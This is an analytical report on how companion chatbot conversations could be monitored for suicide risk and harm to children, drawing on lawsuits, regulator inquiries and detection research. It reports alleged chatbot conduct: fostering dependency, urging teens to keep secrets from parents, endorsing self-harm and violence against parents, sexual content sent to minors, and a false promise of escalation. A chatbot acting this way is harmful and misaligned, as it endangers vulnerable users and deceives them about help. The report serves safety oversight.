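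Hero's replies are another warning sign. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) reports that when Peralta talked about her fears, the chatbot encouraged her to rely on it, telling her that it was there to "lend an ear" whenever she needed it. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot offered no crisis resources when she spoke of suicide. A monitor that counted referrals to help would have worked in the Raine case, but here it would apparently have found none and flagged nothing. To catch cases like this, a monitor would need to read both sides of the conversation and look for disclosures that the chatbot's next reply fails to address, because an offer to listen that is harmless after a bad day at school is a serious failure after a statement of suicidal intent.

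Peralta's mother also found that chatbots on the app had sent her daughter sexually explicit content. A system that kept a separate record for each character might have detected suicidal statements in the chats with Hero and sexual messages in other chats without connecting them to the same child. A pseudonymous history of the whole account would have shown both.

Her parents told CBS News that they had carefully monitored her life online and offline but had never heard of the app. They learned only in 2025 that she had discussed suicide with a chatbot. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents the family, says she expressed suicidal thoughts only to the chatbots. That is difficult to prove, since she may have told a friend without the lawyers knowing, but if it is true, the chat logs were the only place anyone could have found the danger in time.

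The Star reports that she repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in her journal before her death, and that Setzer had written the same words in his. She appeared to believe that by dying she could join the character in its own reality. The phrase contains no word that would trigger a self-harm filter, and many people who write about moving between worlds are only imagining a story. It becomes worrying when the same person has also talked about suicide. The known examples in her case come from a paper journal, so a monitor could have detected the phrase only if she had also used it in the chats.

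### The Texas and New York cases

Two families sued Character.AI in Texas in December 2024. One case concerns a girl who was nine when she first used the app and eleven when her family sued. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), the complaint alleges that the app exposed her to "hypersexualized content" and that she developed sexualized behaviours prematurely. IBTimes UK's *Parents File Lawsuit Against Character.AI* adds that she had misstated her age and used the app for two years before her parents found out.

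The sexual content came from the bot, and any one conversation could have revealed it. The girl's recorded age would have been misleading, so a monitor could have learned that she was a child only if she revealed it in the chats or if age prediction worked on her. Nine-year-olds may be easier to recognise than sixteen-year-olds because their spelling and interests differ more from an adult's, but a child who mostly pressed buttons or copied phrases would give a program little of her own writing to analyse. The changes in her behaviour happened offline.

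The second Texas case concerns a 17-year-old boy and adds a new warning sign, hostility to parents. His parents had limited his recreational screen time to two hours a day. Tech Policy Press quotes the complaint, which alleges that the app convinced him this was serious child abuse, belittled him when he complained, and suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response. A "psychologist" character allegedly told him that his parents had stolen his childhood, and another character described self-harm to him and said that "it felt good". Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers also represent these families, says that several chatbots encouraged him to hurt himself.

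These signals come from the chatbot, and most would be visible in one conversation. Ordinary hostility toward parents is harder to classify than approval of self-harm or murder, because teenagers complain about their parents constantly and a sympathetic reply is usually harmless. Some children are abused at home, and a chatbot that defended every parent would fail them. A classifier could look for a mismatch between the complaint and the answer, as when a child objects to a screen-time rule and the chatbot calls the rule abuse. One bad character might be its creator's fault, but the same encouragement from several characters suggests a problem in the underlying software. Detecting that pattern would require a conversation history across characters.

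Distress over losing access is a sign of dependency that a monitor cannot easily observe, because a user who has lost access cannot write to the chatbot. The boy complained in the chats about the limits on his access, but the self-harm and aggression towards his parents that followed took place at home, according to IBTimes UK. Setzer wrote about his longing for Dany in his journal once he no longer had his phone. A monitor can see only what comes before and after the loss of access, such as complaints about a coming ban, attempts to log in from other devices, and whatever the user writes on returning.

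The New York suit was one of three that families filed in September 2025, along with Peralta's and another from Colorado. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes the three suits as concerning children's suicide, attempted suicide and sexual content. It does not specify which signals came from which child, so we cannot tell from it which ones appeared in the New York case.

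### The company's defence and the settlements

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, called Setzer's death tragic and said it took users' safety very seriously. Google, which the families also sued because it had hired the app's founders and licensed its technology, told CBS News it had played no part in developing the app. By the time of Garcia's lawsuit, Character Technologies said it had added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention lifeline when they write certain terms. The pop-up might have appeared when Setzer or Peralta wrote about suicide directly, but it would have been much less likely to appear for the phrase "come home".

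AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that Character.AI's first defence in court relied on the First Amendment, the part of the US constitution that protects free speech. The company argued that courts had consistently rejected negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. This defence would have ended the case even if every allegation was true, so it did not include the company's own account of the chats. In the Raine case, the public did get a second account, because OpenAI's defence relied on details of the boy's chats.

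On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including wrongful death and a claim under Florida's law against unfair trade practices. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Accounts of her ruling on speech differ. The family's lawyers say she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. According to a more cautious news report carried by the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", and accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. The second account is more likely to be right because it quotes her. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true to decide the motion to dismiss, so her ruling is not evidence of what the chats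 contained or what a monitor could have found.

On 7 January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle before trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Law360 reports that the settlements covered several lawsuits, including those over two teenagers' suicides. The five lawsuits came from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, and the settlement terms are confidential. Settling is not an admission of liability, and it meant that no expert examined the full logs in open court, so outsiders still can't count or date Setzer's suicidal messages.

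Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, but Kentucky's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that a feature called Stories still lets them set up explicit and romantic scenarios between chatbots. The user may write very little in such a story, so a monitor would have to rely almost entirely on what the chatbots write to each other.

The table lists the main signals by case. "Offline" marks evidence that no level of access to the conversations would have revealed.

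| Case | Signal alleged or reported | Side | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Romantic and sexual scenes | Both | Level 1 for the content; level 2 if he gave his age in another chat |
| Garcia | Demand for loyalty | Bot | Level 1 |
| Garcia | Statements about suicide | User | Level 1 |
| Garcia | Apparent encouragement, and repeated returns to the subject | Bot | Level 1, reading the whole conversation |
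| Garcia | "Come home" | Both | Level 2, or level 1 if one chat held the earlier messages |
| Garcia | Lost interest in school and sport; journal entries | Offline | None |
| Peralta | 55 statements of suicidal feelings | User | Level 1 for each, level 2 for a total across chats |
| Peralta | Invitation to rely on the chatbot, with no referral to help | Bot | Level 1, reading both sides |
| Peralta | Sexual content alongside suicidal statements | Both | Level 2 if different characters were involved |
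| Texas, girl | Sexual content sent to a child who had misstated her age | Bot | Level 1 for the content, level 3 for her age unless she revealed it |
| Texas, boy | Approval of self-harm and hostility to parents | Bot | Level 1 |
| Texas, boy | Complaints about screen-time limits | User | Level 1, but weak alone |
| Texas, boy | Aggression and self-harm after the limits | Offline | None |
| Kentucky | Explicit or romantic stories between chatbots | Bot | Level 1 for the content, level 3 for the user's age |

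## What did the FTC ask, and what have regulators learned?

Most of the evidence in the lawsuits comes from chats that families found on a child's device. The companies' own records, such as which messages their classifiers flagged and whether anyone read them, are mostly not public. Regulators can demand those records, and in September 2025 the FTC asked seven companies for them in detail. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published any findings or answers. Australia's online safety regulator has published answers from four companion chatbot companies, including the maker of Character.AI. Those answers include no figure for how often any company's self-harm detection was wrong.

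### The orders of September 2025

The FTC announced its orders on 11 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). They went to Google's parent Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Instagram's owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3–0 to use section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC said allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Companies must still answer a 6(b) order, and a company official must swear to the answers. Each company had 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so the first answers were due in late October 2025 unless the company negotiated changes.

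The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the template for all seven orders, has 23 numbered items. Most cover the period from January 2022, which includes all the conversations that Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine had with chatbots. The FTC defined an AI companion broadly, as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment, so ChatGPT counts as one. It also defined "negative impact" broadly, as any actual or potential adverse effect of a chatbot's messages, design or use, including excessive use. A company therefore cannot leave out dependency just because no single reply was harmful.

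Item 12, on testing before release, requires a company to explain how it chose which harms to monitor, which metrics and thresholds a new version had to meet, and who approved the release. Item 13 covers monitoring after release, including whether the company relied on classifiers, human reviewers or complaints. Item 14 requires the company to list the safeguards it considered after release and explain why it rejected any. Those reasons would be directly relevant to the Raine case, in which the family alleges that OpenAI's software could end a conversation but that the company instructed it not to.

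Many items require separate figures for children under 13, teenagers aged 13 to 17, young adults aged 18 to 24, and older users. For each group, item 8 covers the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes spent per day, month by month. The 95th percentile, which only one user in twenty exceeds, matters because heavy users barely affect the median. If it were four hours for teenagers on ChatGPT, Adam Raine's average of 3.7 hours would be less unusual than surveys suggest, and a time limit would flag many more people.

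These figures can only be as accurate as the ages the companies hold. The Texas girl who misstated her age would presumably appear in the wrong age group. Item 16 partly addresses this by requiring companies to describe every method they used or considered for checking or estimating age, and what they do when a user's messages suggest that the user is a minor.

Item 22 covers conversation data. The FTC's order counts chats and persistent identifiers as personal information, which includes pseudonymous chat histories. Companies must list any summaries or inferences they generate from chats and state what these are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept. A company that already infers users' moods or interests to personalise its product would find it hard to argue that looking for signs of harm in the same chats is impractical.

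### Which answers would show that a company was looking?

The answers to item 21 would probably be the most useful. The item covers internal metrics on minors' use, including time of day and any "content markers, linguistic indicators, or behavioral signals that trigger review or intervention". The table matches this and other items to the signs alleged in the lawsuits.

| Sign in the lawsuits | Items | Answer that would show the company looked for it |
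|---|---|---|
| Self-harm flags accumulating on one account | 13, 21 | A limit on flags per account, and what happens when an account passes it |
| Long or late-night use | 8, 18, 21 | A threshold for hours or time of day that starts a review |
| Sexual scenes with a child | 10 | The rate of sexual messages sent to minors, by age group |
| A user mentioning his or her age | 16 | A change in the chatbot's behaviour after such a message |
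| A chatbot urging secrecy or reliance on itself | 12, 13 | A test or classifier for these replies |

Comparing a company's answers to items 18 and 21 would be especially informative. Item 18 covers how the company measures user behaviour for any purpose, including the number, length and timing of chats. If the company described detailed timing data there but, under item 21, listed no timing signal that triggers a review, it would have had evidence of lost sleep and used it only for other purposes. Those purposes might appear under item 7, which covers plans to make chats longer or more frequent.

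Item 15 requires a dated list of incidents with the user's age group and the company's response, but it covers only chatbot messages that the company has linked to harm and user messages that break its rules. A girl who writes that she wants to die may not be breaking any rule. If the chatbot then gives a sympathetic reply that the company considers harmless, the exchange need not appear in the list. Many of Peralta's 55 statements to Hero could be missing for that reason. Items 13 and 21 are broad enough to cover such messages, but a company could answer them with a general description of its methods.

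### What the FTC has done since

The public may never see each company's answers. Under the order, the FTC may report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and it must usually give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. An aggregate report could still show how many of the seven companies monitored accounts over time.

On 13 January 2026 a lawyer at Normand, a firm that represented Megan Garcia, filed a freedom of information request for FTC staff assessments of chatbot harm to children and for the agency's communications with AI companies. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* suggests the firm may want evidence that companies could have foreseen the harm, which would help in later lawsuits.

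On 30 September 2026, the FTC also confirmed a different investigation, into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency gave no details, and nothing it has said connects that investigation to its study of companion chatbots.

### What four companies told Australia's regulator

On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to the companies behind the companion chatbots Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Of these companies, only Character.AI's maker had also received an FTC order. The notices covered July to September 2025, and eSafety published a summary of the replies in March 2026. eSafety did not test the companies' claims, so the replies are best read as each company's own account of its safeguards, given under threat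 of a penalty.

None of the four had a reliable age check in that period, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026). They relied on app store ratings, users' stated ages, or both. The table shows their other differences.

| Service | When it found an underage user | Monitoring for self-harm | Referral to help | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Banned or suspended the account | Checked user and chatbot messages on all relevant models | Yes | 37 |
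| Chai | Took no action | Checked user messages on some models, and chatbot messages on all models it hosted | No, according to eSafety, though Chai described one | 6.5 |
| Nomi | Banned or suspended the account | Checked user messages on half its models | No | None dedicated |
| Chub AI | Banned or suspended the account | None | No | None |

Character.AI had the most extensive safeguards, but some of them depended on the age it had on record. For all users, it offered a referral when a message matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. In the version for under-18s, it also ran a classifier over the chatbot's replies and could offer a referral based on them. Because the age check was weak, a child could sign up as an adult and miss this second check. Running the classifier for all users would have avoided this problem without collecting more data.

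eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, as a way to notice when a conversation takes a bad turn. None of the companies used it. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it classified what the user was trying to achieve. That objection has some force, since a sad scene in a story may mean nothing about its writer. But a classifier of intentions faces the same difficulty when a user like Setzer speaks through a character. Nomi said that a well-trained language model could recognise distress and respond with empathy by itself, which leaves the chatbot to monitor its own conversations. A chatbot that misreads a user's distress would then probably fail to report it as well.

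eSafety lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they wrote about self-harm, but elsewhere in the same report Chai says that it passed such messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Timing most likely explains the discrepancy, since eSafety also lists the redirection of harmful prompts among the improvements that Chai made or planned after it received the notice. The report also gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models that lacked self-harm checks on the chatbot's messages: 17% in the main text and 83% in the description of the chart.

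The most disappointing answers concern accuracy. eSafety asked for the error rate of each detection tool:

- Chub AI had none.
- Nomi had once had figures for some tools but no longer recorded them.
- Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low.
- Character.AI said that it measured precision and recall, but that its methods did not produce a single error rate.

Character.AI's answer is reasonable but incomplete. It is reasonable because precision and recall are more informative than one combined figure. If the company had published them, outsiders could have judged whether it caught most disclosures or only the most obvious ones.

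User reports are a poor measure of harm. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide, about seven a day, and 3,164 about pornography. Users have to recognise a problem and choose to report it, and a teenager attached to a character has little reason to do either. Chai's 28 confirmed reports about self-harm and Nomi's two are therefore almost no evidence of how safe those services were.

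Three of the companies, all except Chub AI, used people's past conversations to improve their models. The report does not describe any of the three comparing an account's chats over time to look for harm, and a lack of stored conversations cannot explain this. Character.AI told under-18s when they had spent an hour on the service, but that reminder responds to one long session and does not detect whether long sessions are becoming a habit.

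Some of the services have since changed. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and ended chat there for under-18s, while Chai stopped offering free access in Australia. Chub AI withdrew from the country. Before that, it told Australians who searched for some characters that the law restricted the content, and suggested using a VPN, which can hide a user's location. Suggesting a VPN in this way helps users evade a safeguard, and no classifier can make up for that.

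### What state attorneys general allege

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check and that the paid version asked for an age without verifying it. It also criticises the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, because parents could receive alerts only if they had linked accounts, which was voluntary, and then only in "limited situations". If that is right, a monitor could detect a crisis without any parent receiving an alert.

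OpenAI disputes the allegations. It told Law360 that its safeguards included age-detection tools and default protections for unidentified users, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Both sides could be partly right, because a tool that estimates a user's age from conversations does not verify it.

Florida also relies on a federal children's privacy rule that requires parental consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13. The rule applies when the company has actual knowledge that the user is under 13. Florida argues that OpenAI has this knowledge because the press has widely reported that young children use ChatGPT, but a court may want evidence about particular users. If so, the rule gives companies a reason not to search chats for signs of a user's age, because what they learn would bring new legal duties that they might otherwise avoid.

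ChatGPT allegedly told Joshua Enneking, an adult who died by suicide in 2025, that it would escalate his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he described specific, imminent plans. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that OpenAI never alerted the authorities to Enneking's plans, according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). A chatbot can invent a policy, so its promise is not evidence that an escalation system existed. But the promise is itself a bot-side signal. A classifier with only level 1 access could look for claims that help is coming and compare them with what the company's software can do.

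Florida's complaint adds little evidence about what OpenAI detected. Its account of the Raine case cites the family's original complaint, so it doesn't corroborate it. Apart from the defendants' public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but doesn't claim direct knowledge.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They mainly claim that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and failed to protect children. Arizona's allegations are the most relevant to detection. The state alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or authorities,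 according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The Raines made a similar allegation, and a monitor could check any single conversation for such replies. Arizona's attorney general also alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise compulsive use among minors, in a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026).

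Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* (2026) reports that some states, in their complaints, seek the deletion of personal information that OpenAI allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. Deleting chats would protect teenagers' privacy, but it could remove the history that a monitor needs to notice gradual change. A court could allow for both privacy and monitoring by letting a company keep only dates and self-harm scores, stored under a random code for a limited time.

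OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Some of the states' allegations may be out of date, because OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California has gone further by requiring regular reports. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, when they express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. Operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites.

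These duties apply to users of any age, so a company can meet them with level 1 access and no identity data. The duties would have covered Peralta's direct statements to Hero, but a protocol that reacted only to explicit messages would miss "come home". New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help.

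SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (suicidal thoughts) but doesn't name a method. Clinicians usually ask patients a fixed set of questions. A company that only reads chats has to infer the answers from what the user writes, so a questionnaire that works well in a clinic may not be valid for scoring conversations.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain identifiers or personal information about users, and the office will publish the data. Families may be able to test whether a protocol works before then, since the law lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator, according to *AI Companions Face FTC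 Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

The yearly count will be easy to misread because it covers referrals, not people. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so one teenager could add more than 100 to the total. If the chatbot never referred Peralta to help, as her family alleges, she would have added nothing.

A low referral count also doesn't mean a service is safe. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 conversations a year in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and each issues at most one referral per conversation. Company A detects 800 of them and also sends 800 referrals by mistake, so it reports 1,600. Company B detects 200, sends 50 by mistake and reports 250. A newspaper comparing the totals could conclude that Company A's chatbot is more dangerous, even though Company A detected four times as many of the conversations involving suicidal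 thoughts. To prevent this, each company would have to publish its estimated recall and precision next to the count, along with the number of accounts that received a referral, which it could do without naming anyone.

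## How well can software recognise suicide risk in a conversation?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that software can find most open statements of suicidal thoughts but is much worse at judging how much danger the writer is in. Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms among ordinary users, because few of them are at risk in any given week.

A monitor goes from scoring single messages to assessing a person in four steps. It scores each message, combines the scores within a conversation, compares the result with the account's earlier weeks, and adds context such as a stated plan. The first two steps need only level 1 access, the third needs level 2, and the context for the fourth can come from either level.

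### Scoring one message

A self-harm score of 95% means the software rates a message as almost certainly about self-harm. The score doesn't measure how much danger the writer is in, so a recovered patient's frank account of an attempt ten years ago may score far higher than a vague goodbye written tonight.

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compares scores from OpenAI's Moderation API with a psychiatrist's ratings of 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. The psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels: mentions of suicide without personal risk, suicidal thoughts, active signs such as planning, and a past or imminent attempt. The researchers measured the tool's performance using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The tool scored 0.860 at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones. It averaged only 0.395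 at assigning posts to the right level, and it put too many posts in the most severe one.

Even the 0.860 is only modestly better than the score of about 0.79 that a program would have got by calling every post high-risk. That baseline is high because the psychiatrist placed 335 of the posts, or 65%, in the two higher levels. All the posts also came from one forum about suicide, so the test didn't measure how well the tool would pick out a suicidal message among homework questions and jokes.

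A better classifier would not solve every problem with single messages, because the information needed to interpret them is often somewhere else:

- Metaphor causes errors in both directions. "This essay is killing me" is almost certainly about the essay, whereas "come home" in the Garcia case was probably about more than going home.
- In fiction, the words belong to a character. A farewell speech may be a drama assignment, or the only form in which a user is willing to say goodbye.
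- A pasted verse about wanting to disappear may be a question about a song. Software could match it to published lyrics, but that would not explain why the user chose it.
- "My friend keeps saying she wants to die" may be true, in which case someone else is in danger. The user may also be describing herself to see how the chatbot reacts. The psychiatrist's scale puts worried reports about other people at the lowest level, which is right only if the friend exists.
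- "Jk, forget it" contains nothing about self-harm, so a classifier that reads only the latest message will score it near zero. The denial is some evidence that the earlier message was a joke, but people also take back true statements that they regret making.

### Combining scores within a conversation

Averaging a conversation's scores can hide its worst messages, as with the mixed replies in the Garcia case. If 38 of 40 messages score 10% for self-harm and two score 80%, the average is only 13.5%.

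Using the highest score has a different weakness. Users who write more would look more at risk, because each message is another chance for a false flag. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 500 harmless messages has a 39% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^500).

Requiring several flags helps, but less than one might hope. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examines detections of psychological risk factors in chatbots' replies. A factor that appeared in one reply was more likely than usual to appear in the next, and different factors tended to appear together. The paper treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of harm, and repeated or combined detections as more informative. But because detections cluster, two flags in a row are not independent evidence. A classifier that mistakes one page of a ghost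 story for a real disclosure will probably make the same mistake on the next page.

A more promising method is to read the messages together instead of adding up their scores. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, built by the health company Sword Health, where most of them work. A small classifier reads each new message along with all the earlier ones. If it detects possible risk, a second model checks whether the user is speaking metaphorically, exaggerating, or describing a past event with no sign of current danger. The system counts the message as risk only if none of these applies. In separate tests on single posts and prompts, the second check improved specificity.

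The main test used 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, whose stories came from real posts about mental health. Five psychologists labelled the conversations. For self-harm, the system's recall was 91% and its specificity 100%. When threats to other people were included, recall was 92% and specificity 85%. The system first flagged risk an average of 1.9 messages away from the point the psychologists had marked, although the median difference was zero. The psychologists themselves usually agreed on whether a conversation contained risk, but when they disagreed about where it began, they differed by about two turns.

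These are the best recent figures for detection across several turns, but the test conditions were easy in some respects. About three-quarters of the conversations contained risk, and a simulated patient may be more forthcoming than an embarrassed teenager. The perfect specificity for self-harm is also uncertain, because finding no false alarms in a few hundred conversations can't rule out a false-alarm rate of half a percent, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms among 10 million users.

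Some companion chatbots seem to do much worse than this. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes tests in which a language model played users in crisis and talked to real companion chatbots. In one conversation, a content filter intervened only at turn 18, after the simulated user had discussed suicide plans at length, and the chat resumed at turn 19 as if nothing had happened. A filter offers little protection if it acts on one message and has no effect on later ones. In another conversation, the user revealed preparations over three consecutive turns, and the chatbot offered no crisis resource in any of its 20 replies.

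### GAUGE: scoring what the chatbot might have written

The methods described so far all analyse finished text. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, proposed GAUGE, which examines how a chatbot generates its reply. A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a probability. GAUGE uses these probabilities to estimate whether the reply is pushing the conversation in a harmful emotional direction, even if its wording is polite.

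The method has two stages. The first learns what harmful replies look like from DiaSafety, a dataset of dialogues that people have labelled safe or harmful:

1. At each step of a reply, GAUGE looks up the probability of every word on a fixed list of emotional words, whether or not the chatbot went on to write it.
2. It takes the logarithms of these probabilities and averages them over the whole reply, which gives a list of numbers, z.
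3. It adjusts a list of weights, λ, towards z if the reply was harmful and away from z if the reply was safe.

In the second stage the weights stay fixed. GAUGE computes z for a new reply and then cos(λ, z), which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the reply's pattern matches the harmful ones. A second measure adds up how far the probability of each emotional word differs from its usual level, weighted by λ. The calculations add only 2% to 3% to the chatbot's running time and need no identity data, but they require access to the model's probabilities.

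The researchers tested GAUGE on other dialogues from DiaSafety, with Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, as the chatbot. They reported AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAUGE, best version | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.59 | 0.36 |
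| HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Instructing the chatbot to refuse unsafe requests | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| ToxicBERT, a classifier for toxic language | 0.34 | 0.26 |

GAUGE did best, but when given a harmful and a safe example, it still rated the safe one as more harmful about one time in three. Its F1 was almost the same as HateBERT's. The abuse classifiers' low scores support the paper's argument that harmful replies are often polite.

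On MinorBench, a set of 299 requests unsuitable for children, GAUGE let through 18 and Llama Guard 3 let through 291. However, the published result includes no harmless requests, so a program that blocked everything would have had a perfect score.

Park and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for teenagers. Their method could give a high risk score to a kind reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" because it contains negative words, and its fixed word list misses slang and emojis. A company could not rely on the method to decide which teenagers need help.

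### Comparing a conversation with earlier weeks

With level 2 access, a monitor can check whether this week's messages are unusual for the account. Researchers tried this on social media before chatbots were common. *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning for Suicide Ideation Detection Through Online Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier model that tracked how users' emotions changed across their past posts to find warning signs.

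Comparing new messages with a user's earlier ones helps to distinguish a teenager who has always made grim jokes from one who started last week. It can also raise false alarms, because exams, a breakup or a grandparent's death will change how almost anyone writes. The more dangerous mistake is to miss a user who was already suicidal when she opened the account, because her messages would show no change. A company should therefore also set a fixed threshold for serious messages that applies whatever the user's history.

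Software may be able to compare conversations across weeks without keeping every old chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false note could make weeks of harmless conversations look suspicious. Neither score measures how often the system failed to write a note when one was needed.

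### Adding plans and other context

A clinician who hears that someone wants to die will ask whether the person has a plan, the means to carry it out and a time in mind. Krishnan and colleagues gave language models a prompt with similar distinctions, including whether the writer was talking about someone else. The best score for placing posts on the right level was 0.562, up from the moderation tool's 0.395. This is a large gain, but many posts were still placed on the wrong level. The psychiatrist who rated the posts also wrote the prompt, so some of the gain may reflect how he draws the boundaries, although he wrote it before rating any posts.

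Giving a model more time to reason made its ratings worse on long, messy Reddit posts and better on short statements written by clinicians. Teenagers' chats are probably more like the Reddit posts, so a company would need to test a reasoning model on real chats before assuming that it helps.

Earlier messages can also explain a private code. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. One user had explained a code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier missed the risk, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

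Context can also mislead a monitor. A detailed suicide plan may come from a novel, and the absence of a plan is only weak evidence of safety. Krishnan and colleagues point out that bereavement or intoxication can lead someone to act on suicidal thoughts very quickly. A low risk rating may therefore be a poor guide to the person's risk a few days later.

### Good replies and good detection are different things

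Many published safety scores measure whether the chatbot's reply was acceptable, not whether software detected suicide risk. A chatbot's reply can be safe or harmful whether or not a separate program flags the conversation.

Detecting suicide risk and responding well to it do not always go together. In the Ash audit, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-injury that the safety classifier had missed, but the chatbot had mostly replied adequately, offering crisis resources in 77 of them. In the Raine case, ChatGPT evidently recognised the subject many times and allegedly still gave dangerous replies.

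OpenAI has acknowledged failures in both ChatGPT's replies and its detection of harmful content. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines filed their lawsuit, the company said that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said that harmful content sometimes got through because a classifier underestimated its severity.

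The Raine family's lawyers have tried to measure how much safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. They cite the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. By their account, the older GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm tests with a single prompt but 73.5% on tests with several turns. Length may explain only part of the drop, because, according to the card, OpenAI designed the multi-turn test to be harder and expected lower scores. To measure the effect of length alone, a tester would need to make the same request early in one conversation and late in another. Both scores are also based on a grading model's judgements of the chatbot's replies, so 73.5% does not mean that a detector missed 26.5% of users at risk.

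Later scores show how much the result depends on the test. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI reported that acceptable replies to users expressing an intention to harm themselves rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on multi-turn tests. In the later system card for GPT-5.1, what appear to be the same two versions both scored 89.3%, though a similar gain on requests for self-harm instructions remained. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported a third pair of figures for suicide-related replies, 77% and 91%, and OpenAI's claim that the new version was over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

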